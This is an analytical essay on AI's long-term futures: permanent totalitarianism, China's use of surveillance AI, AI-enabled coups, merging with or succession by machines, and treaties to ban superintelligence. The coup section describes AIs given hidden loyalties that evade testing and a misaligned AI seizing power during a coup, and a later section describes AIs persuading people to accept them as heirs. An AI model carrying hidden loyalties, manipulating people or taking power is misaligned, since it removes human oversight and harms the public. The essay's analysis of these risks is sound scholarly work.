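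Caplan considers this last check by far the most important. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008) while acknowledging the guesswork behind it. In the chapter, he adds that the chance falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. If those were the only two possibilities and *p* were the chance of a single world state, then

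0.25*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.20. So most of his 5% comes from a fairly high chance of world government. Someone who thinks a world government is very unlikely should give a much lower figure, unless they also think that AI could let one country dominate the rest without formally uniting them. Caplan wrote long before today's AI, and the technologies he discussed in most detail were genetic and medical.

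80,000 Hours doesn't think permanent totalitarianism is particularly likely, because a regime would have to solve hard technical problems while its own citizens and the rest of the world resisted. It would also have to remove all four checks on its power. If AI had an even chance of removing each one independently, the chance of removing all four would be about 6%. The danger is greater than that, because an AI loyal and capable enough to run an army could probably also run the factories and carry out its master's wishes after his death.

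### Keeping the same values for a million years

Caplan worried about a regime that lasted a thousand years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could keep one going for at least millions of years. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Computers can store a very detailed description of someone's values without losing any of it, because they can keep many copies and correct errors.
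2. If people know how to align AI, they can build AIs that pursue those values faithfully. Fresh copies of the original AI can check whether the ones now in charge have drifted.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself, nobody on Earth can overthrow it later.

The first step is the most secure. Suppose the regime keeps 11 copies of its founding instructions, each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and once a year the machines compare them and restore the version that most copies share. The instructions are in danger only if six or more copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about

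462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of 11. Over a million years, this adds up to a risk of about 0.04%.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a mistake in the original would be in every copy. Even perfectly stored instructions can be unclear in new circumstances. An order to protect the nation's borders, for instance, is hard to apply once most citizens are uploads. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the AIs ask a copy of the original mind what it would have wanted. That is reasonable, though a mind from the distant past might have no settled view on such a case.

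The method also addresses part of Borretti's worry about drifting values. A regime that cares more about stability than improvement could forbid its AIs to modify themselves, or restore an old copy whenever it found a difference. This would slow its progress, which matters only if the regime has rivals. The second step therefore depends on the third, which assumes that the regime has already defeated its rivals.

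Holden Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail. There is still no direct evidence about lock-in, because no institution has ever been able to compare its current leaders with exact copies of its founders.

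People could also lock in a bad arrangement without a tyrant, by setting up a world body in good faith and then finding they can't get rid of it. Forethought therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Expiry dates won't stop anyone determined to stay in power forever, but they could protect people from their own well-meant mistakes. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. In the 1960s, countries created Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

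### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps autocrats comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of political unrest, government purchases and new software from facial-recognition companies. The data included 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

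The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. Purchases rose only slightly just before unrest and much more in the quarter after it. To check that something else, such as rapid growth, wasn't causing both, they also used local weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on what the police buy. The results were similar. Places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police agencies that had bought more of the AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if dictators can rely on fewer people.

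It was harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest. A simple comparison would mislead, because the places most prone to protest buy the most equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how much unrest followed when the weather was suitable for protest. Such weather had a smaller effect in prefectures where the police had built up more facial recognition. AI that other parts of government had bought made no such difference, so the prefectures weren't calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

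The contracts helped the companies as well. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression funded innovation that made repression easier, although economists have often thought that autocracy discourages innovation.

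Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability doesn't come mainly from AI, at least so far. Their records of unrest also rely on news reports, so a city that got better at hiding its protests would look calmer too. In November 2022, after years of investment in cameras, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. The police used phone data and cameras to find some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance seems to make protest rarer and riskier, but not impossible.

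In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Purchases from China coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but the paper can't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government already becoming more repressive has more use for surveillance.

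Forethought suggests several ways to stop autocracies from using AI to entrench themselves or dominate the world. Developers could build communication tools that are hard to censor even with advanced AI, and democracies could protect their models from theft and limit exports of the technology. Democracies could also develop AI faster, though Forethought concedes that measures like these could feed an arms race. A democracy that won the race might not remain democratic, since it too would no longer need its citizens' labour. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists an extremely long-lasting totalitarian regime among the possible effects, but describes it as unclear whether AI will make political power more equal or less.

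### How a few people could take over a democracy

An established democracy is hard to overthrow because so many people have to help. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the coup needed only ten people, that chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

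*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of government might insist on military and police AIs that are loyal to him personally rather than to the law or the constitution. Someone at an AI company might give its systems a loyalty that stays hidden until they run much of the government and the army. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use its superior strategy, hacking and weapons design against everyone else. These routes can overlap, and the plotters could be politicians, military officers or company executives. Amodei, who runs an AI company, also includes such companies among the possible culprits in his essay.

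The safeguards that Forethought draws from this work match the three dangers fairly closely:

- Rules would require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup.
- Thorough testing would look for secret loyalties, and tight security would limit what even senior executives could do to a model.
- The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, more than one branch of government would oversee it, and companies would have to disclose enough for outsiders to notice a danger.

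The first of these is weakest against an elected leader who changes the law before giving the order, because an AI that obeys the law would then help him. The second depends on tests that can find a deliberately hidden loyalty, and no reliable test exists. The third is probably the most robust because it doesn't depend on the good behaviour of any one AI, but it has to be in place before the plot begins.

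A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson and colleagues' work argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out, and at that moment can't easily use people to keep the AI under control. So the attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. This gives a careful plotter a good reason to hesitate, but an overconfident one would go ahead, and the result might then be a takeover by AI instead of a dictatorship.

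### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026, an argument over such limits became public. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was using Anthropic's model Claude and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department replied that it had no interest in either, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a product they have bought.

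The department set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused to give way. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", a measure meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

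Amodei had argued a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals, and that they should never use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. The dispute shows how little a company can do to enforce such a limit by itself. Having several suppliers of military AI makes it harder for one company to control an army through secretly loyal AI, but the dispute shows that it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses its demands.

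In a statement that day for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark argued that people's safety and basic rights shouldn't depend on a company's internal policy, and urged lawmakers to legislate the limits. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit because US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Each record may show very little, but an AI could combine billions of them into an account of where every citizen goes, whom they meet and what they read, and much of this could be legal. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court's permission before buying such data, but the Senate never voted on it.

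## Merging with machines and being succeeded by them

Most AI scenarios keep people and machines apart and differ over which has power. In others, people become partly or wholly machine, or willingly leave the future to machines. Writers often call all of this "merging", but the term covers three separate changes.

Enhancement adds technology to a living person and makes them a cyborg. The usual example is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or stimulates it. Uploading copies a person's mind onto a computer, which the original brain may not survive. Succession replaces people with AIs that were never human, and the people accept these AIs as their heirs. Conn compares the people in Tegmark's descendants scenario to parents proud of a child who can do what they only dreamed of, "even if they can't live to see it all".

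| Change | What happens to people | Who holds control | Whose values steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | They live on with new abilities | Enhanced people, unless the technology or its makers direct them | Their own, though the technology may alter them |
| Uploading | Copies of their minds run on computers | Uploads, or whoever owns the computers | Those of the people whose minds get copied most |
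| Succession | They die out, more or less gently | AIs | The AIs', partly inherited from people |

### Whether a faster connection would keep people in control

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of enhancement. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) credits his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with the idea that people will merge with technology, and notes that such accounts are usually utopian. In a 2024 sequel, Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots would connect people's brains to remote computers, and that by 2045 people would be a million times more intelligent. If he is right, people will become superintelligent themselves and won't need to fear a superintelligence.

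Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with a similar aim. He argues that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a faster link to the brain would let them live in symbiosis with AI. His argument assumes that the body is what slows people down and that a faster link would give them control.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, dispute the first assumption. They measure behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist writes two words a second. With five letters to a word, and only about one bit per letter because English is so predictable, that is

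2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Fingers don't seem to be the main bottleneck. In one contest, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then solved it in a little over 7 seconds. If hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been much faster than turning it.

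The rate varies by task, from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. Ten is therefore a rough average, but all these rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses collect. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

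The implant maker Paradromics disagrees. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* counts 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second, which gives

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely and separately chosen. But joints move together, and someone picking up a cup doesn't decide on the angle of each finger. The 465 bits describe how a body moves and are a poor measure of how quickly a person makes decisions. Paradromics argues more convincingly that a blind person may want to see the Grand Canyon, not hear a description of it. That is a good reason to give patients richer implants, but it doesn't show that anyone could keep up with an AI.

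Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of thought remains possible. But he expects diminishing returns from reading more neurons, because an implant's user still has to form an intention and confirm it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had other doubts about brain-computer interfaces. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the benefits from a screen and a keyboard. The eyes already deliver more data than the brain can make sense of. He also thought it would be hard to transfer thoughts directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

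A person who communicates slowly can still have control. A president can stop a war with a single yes or no, which is one bit. Understanding the choice matters more than answering quickly. If an AI makes a million yes-or-no decisions a second, a person answering at 10 bits per second can review at most one in 100,000 of them, and a link ten times faster would raise that to one in 10,000. The person would still have to set general policies and trust the AI with the rest, as the owner of a genie would.

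Kurzweil's version avoids this by speeding up thought itself. But then the added machinery does most of the thinking, and it isn't clear that the original person is still in charge. Competition makes this worse, because a cyborg whose slow biological part has the last word could lose to an AI with no biological part. Something similar happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the best programs, but the programs then improved so much that the human partner had little to add.

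An implant could reduce people's control over their own lives. Jiang points out that a device with enough electrodes could pick up emotions its user hasn't expressed, or a word the user considered and rejected. A surveillance state would learn far more from this data than from location records.

### What implants can do so far

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. It reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement, and a computer uses them to move a cursor. In *The Merge*, Vance calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and describes AI as fused into his brain. The claim about AI goes too far, since any AI he uses runs on the computer.

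Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own figures. By the company's measure, an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second. Several implant users have reached that range, and one has passed 10. Some users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a great achievement for people who can't use their hands, but it only brings them to roughly the speed that Zheng and Meister would expect of anyone.

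The closest thing yet to Musk's symbiosis is a Neuralink prototype from autumn 2026. A participant who had lost the ability to speak used his implant to phone his wife and give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that carried them out on a computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) cautions that Neuralink had tested the prototype with one person and had published no detailed data on its speed or accuracy. Healthy people can already instruct such agents by talking to them.

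That November, the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then, but Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains unapproved.

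### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Uploading would need far more than an interface. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work in three stages:

1. Record the living brain, to learn how its neurons behave.
2. Map its wiring after death. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. AI traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes.
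3. Build a computer model of the neurons and their connections, adjust it until it matches the recordings, and run it, ideally in a simulated or robotic body.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. So a chatbot trained on a dead person's messages isn't an upload, even if it sounds exactly like them.

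The most complete results so far come from fruit flies. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes the decade of work behind it. Within days, programmers had connected a model based on the map to the video game *Doom*. But *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) reports that the programmers decided which cells would count as moving or shooting, so the fly's brain wasn't playing the game in any natural sense.

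In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains how much of such a fly is guesswork. In the best-known model of the fly brain, published in 2024, only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from the map. Another program predicts which chemical signal each contact uses, and all the neurons share the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold of every neuron. When the researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the neuron that extends the feeding tube, as it should. They tested other predictions by activating particular cells in live flies, and only some were confirmed.

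This is progress towards understanding brains, but it is a long way from uploading an individual. The map doesn't show how strong the signal at each contact is or how learning changes it, and people's memories probably depend on both. A virtual fly can walk convincingly without remembering anything that happened to the original, but a person's upload would be a failure if it lacked that person's memories.

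Emulation of larger brains is further behind. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a supercomputer simulation of a whole mouse cortex, the outer part of the brain. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, presents it as a tool for studying diseases such as epilepsy. The simulation is not an upload of any particular mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that scientists still don't know which biological details an emulation needs.

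The cost of mapping a nervous system has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for a worm in the 1980s to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion for a human map, which would require a price of about $1.16 per neuron, and projects that costs could fall to around $1 per neuron by 2030. The map would still show only how the neurons are connected.

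### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of what might happen if uploading worked. He calls uploads "ems", short for emulations, and assumes they arrive before anyone builds AI as capable as people by other means.

The most important fact about ems is that they are easy to copy, and each copy is ready at once with all the original's skills. Suppose firms pay an engineer $40 an hour, and the computer and electricity for an em of that engineer cost $3 an hour. Each extra copy earns $37 an hour more than it costs, so someone will make another. As copies compete for work, the wage falls until it is close to $3. Human wages can stay far above subsistence partly because it takes more than 20 years to raise and train another engineer.

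Hanson draws many other conclusions from standard economics. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred people who make the most productive workers. They would typically think about a thousand times faster than people, so a year of an em's life would pass in less than nine hours, and the economy might double every month or so. Some copies would be made for a single task and then end or retire. Ems would be poor in that they had to work most of the time to pay for their computers, but they could live in beautiful virtual homes and never feel hungry. Ordinary people would have no jobs and would live on investments, as long as the ems respected their property.

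Hanson's argument about wages is strong if anyone may make as many copies as they like. A law could limit copying, but any country or company that ignored it would have much cheaper workers, so the limit would need wide enforcement. His assumption that ems come first now looks doubtful, because companies already sell AI agents that write software, while researchers are still struggling to emulate a fly's brain. But the argument about wages applies equally to any AI that can do an engineer's job.

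Human minds would stay in charge in an em economy, but humanity's values would change. Competition would favour people who love work and don't mind that some of their copies will soon end. People who would rather spend the day with their children would have few copies, or none.

### Gradual replacement and copying

Whether a person survives being uploaded is a separate question. Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and starts running the upload. You are still in the chair and the upload is somewhere else, so it seems obvious that you haven't become the upload. If the machine then kills you, it is hard to see how your death could turn the upload into you. A scan that destroys the brain has the same result, a dead person and a running upload, so it seems you wouldn't survive that either.

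Replacing the brain gradually seems safer. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon models a thin layer of the brain, and the patient can press a button to let the model take over from that layer. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and moves on to the next. The patient never seems to die, and by the end a computer is doing all the thinking.

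The button is a weaker test than it appears, because if the model does exactly what the tissue did, the patient will report no change even if some experience has disappeared. David Chalmers has argued that this would be very strange, since a rational person would be completely wrong about their own experience while it faded. His argument makes fading less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers also compared gradual replacement of the brain with destructive copying. If replacing a brain over several years preserves the person, perhaps replacing it over a day or a second does too, and then it is hard to say why destructive copying should be any different. (Even over ten years, a surgeon would have to replace about 270 of the brain's 86 billion neurons every second.) But if the upload isn't the original person, gradual replacement may also be a slow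 death. Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safer choice.

The surgeon could also keep the removed tissue and put it back together. There would then be two people with an equal claim to be the patient, just as there are after a harmless scan. Gradual replacement avoids that problem only if nobody keeps the parts. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded from cases of this kind that survival matters less than people think. He thought the important thing is for someone in the future to have the right connections to your memories, intentions and character, even if two people have them and neither is strictly you.

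Parfit's view comforts people who care mainly about their projects more than it comforts people who are afraid of dying. Whether an upload is the same person as the original also matters to the claim that people could keep control by uploading themselves. A faithful upload would want what the original wanted, so human values could continue to shape the future either way. But if the upload is someone else, the original people have given up control to very humanlike successors.

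### The case for accepting heirs

Moravec expected machines to outgrow people whether or not people uploaded themselves. He called the machines humanity's "mind children", because they would inherit its culture and knowledge instead of its genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, then "silently fade away", as elderly parents do when their children make their own way in the world.

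Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), has made a more systematic case. In a 2023 talk, he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

- No single authority decides what humanity does.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
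- They won't stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

The last of these is less certain than it sounds. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, though the differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap Sutton has in mind. The first is a reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but countries without a common ruler have still agreed to ban biological weapons and to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, just as death is inevitable and people reasonably try to delay it.

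Sutton welcomes succession because he thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Others argue that preferring humans is mere prejudice. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for wanting to protect humanity from digital life. Page had a point if the digital beings have lives as rich as ours, since it is hard to see why being made of cells should matter in itself. But people can object to being replaced without thinking that AIs matter less than they do, just as I can object to someone taking my house even if he would enjoy it more.

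Moravec and Sutton give people a reason to relax about being replaced, but Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, sets a standard for successors that most possible AIs would fail. By a "worthy successor", he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He asks whether it would be conscious and whether it would go on creating new forms of value. He doesn't think the present race between companies is likely to produce such a successor, so he wants governments to coordinate before it is too late.

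### Consciousness, consent and approval

Being succeeded by AI that isn't conscious would be terrible. Bostrom calls a society full of technological marvels, with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". People couldn't find out whether an AI was conscious by asking it, because an AI trained on countless human descriptions of joy and grief could describe them well whether or not it felt anything.

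A faithful emulation of a brain would have the best claim to consciousness of any machine, because its reports of experience would have the same internal causes as a person's. An AI trained on human writing has learned only from what those causes produce. It might still be conscious in its own way, but its eloquence is poor evidence of that. Replacing humanity before anyone finds better evidence would be an enormous and irreversible gamble.

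Succession could happen without killing anyone if people had fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 8 billion people would dwindle to almost none in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. This would be fully consensual only if everyone in every generation chose it, and some people would surely want more children. If the AIs let them have as many as they liked, humanity would probably survive and coexist with the AIs. If the AIs stopped them, people would be replaced against their wishes, even if the AIs did it gently.

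The AIs could also bring about this acceptance themselves. Conn's summary of the scenario describes the AIs as "making us view them as our worthy descendants", which leaves open whether they deserve it. Parents shape their children's characters for years before the children can influence them much, but AIs would soon be far better at persuasion than humans and might write most of what humans read. Companies already train AIs partly on what users like, and the ratings of Claude's more worrying conversations suggest that what users like isn't always good for them.

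People could guard against this by deciding what a worthy heir would be before any AI can persuade them that it is one, and by keeping the power to change their minds. But they would then be judging beings they know very little about, and if they waited to learn more, much of what they learned would come from the AIs.

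## Futures in which superintelligence is never built

If superintelligence is never built, nobody will have to live under an AI ruler or judge whether an AI is a worthy successor to humanity. Progress could stall, states could agree to stop it, societies could give up advanced technology, or another disaster could come first. Whatever prevents superintelligence would have to do so permanently, because a 20-year stall or a treaty that collapses after 30 years would only postpone the other scenarios.

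### Whether progress is stalling

AI-Fizzle could happen because AI's costs outgrow its usefulness, or because people reject it. Aaronson and Barak note that many would blame nuclear power's unfulfilled promise more on social and political causes than on technical ones. But each country made its own decision about nuclear power. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. If one country similarly rejected AI, others could keep developing it.

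On the forum LessWrong, AI-Fizzle means a future in which AI affects civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did. This is a stronger claim than saying superintelligence is never built, because AI could have a much larger effect as a normal technology without ever becoming superintelligent.

In the Plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress has flattened by late 2026. Artificial data fails to make up for the shortage of real data, and agents lose track of long tasks. Businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors stop paying for ever larger models.

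The real figures for 2026 look different. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

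The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 points, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than in earlier years. Investment is also rising. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before.

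The scenario's assumptions about reliability and adoption have held up better. An AI that completes 16-hour tasks half the time also fails at them half the time. If it were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to

16 × log(0.99) ÷ log(0.5) ≈ 0.23 hours,

or about 14 minutes. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents to work on questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the results. And according to MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but the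 number of software releases by only 30%.

These findings are good evidence that usefulness grows more slowly than test scores. They aren't evidence that progress has stalled, because each covers only one point in time and earlier models would probably have done worse.

The figures on the other side are strong evidence against a stall at the level of 2024 or 2025, but weak evidence against one that begins in 2029, and they don't show that superintelligence is coming. METR's tasks are mostly programming and similar computer work with a clear measure of success. If the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time kept doubling every four and a half months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 31 months. Completing half of some year-long software projects is still far from outperforming the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Epoch's index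 has no score that marks superintelligence, and no trend can rule out a ceiling higher than the latest point on the graph.

### Pauses and permanent bans

Unlike a permanent ban, a pause ends on a set date or once certain conditions are met. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes two proposals for time-limited pauses. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years.

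A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be permanent if either condition were never met. Aguirre would also let humanity build more powerful systems later, provided that it had learned how to do so safely and chose to do so deliberately.

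Few proposals rule out superintelligence for good. One that does is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other US lawmakers presented in September 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

### What inspectors would have to count

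To prevent superintelligence, a law or treaty has to restrict something that inspectors can measure before it is built. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limiting computing power and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, go into much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think their agreement might have to last for decades.

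Their draft counts the calculations a computer performs while it trains an AI:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs neither.
- Models that already exist may receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

The top limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

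To enforce these limits, states would track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need at least

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

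or two years, to reach the top limit. Someone could try to link several small clusters, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a fast connection or work together.

Improvements in training methods pose a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years, training would need 1/81 as many operations, and the hidden cluster could do in nine days what used to take two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better general methods and research that would help people evade the inspectors, with exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that monitored training used only approved techniques.

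Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors can look for that too. But it also expects AI to automate much of this research. Interviews with human scientists would then reveal little, and inspectors would have to find out what the permitted chips were being used for.

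In the ten-year pause described in Nautilus, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. People could keep using the AI they have, so they would give up less during the pause. Scher and colleagues would object that controlling new chips isn't enough, because the chips already in data centres could train a dangerous model.

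### Whether a ban would hold

The case that states could enforce a ban rests mainly on hardware. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues expect that if those two governments agreed, they could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. Under the draft, either government could veto decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so the pause would achieve little.

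They acknowledge that the agreement could fail if a state ran a secret project or someone found a way to build AI with far fewer chips. A country could also leave openly and start training at once, because the draft lets countries keep their existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI they already use.

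The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence than it seems. It has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Four new nuclear powers in more than 50 years is a fairly good result for a weapons treaty, but a treaty against superintelligence would fail the first time anyone built one.

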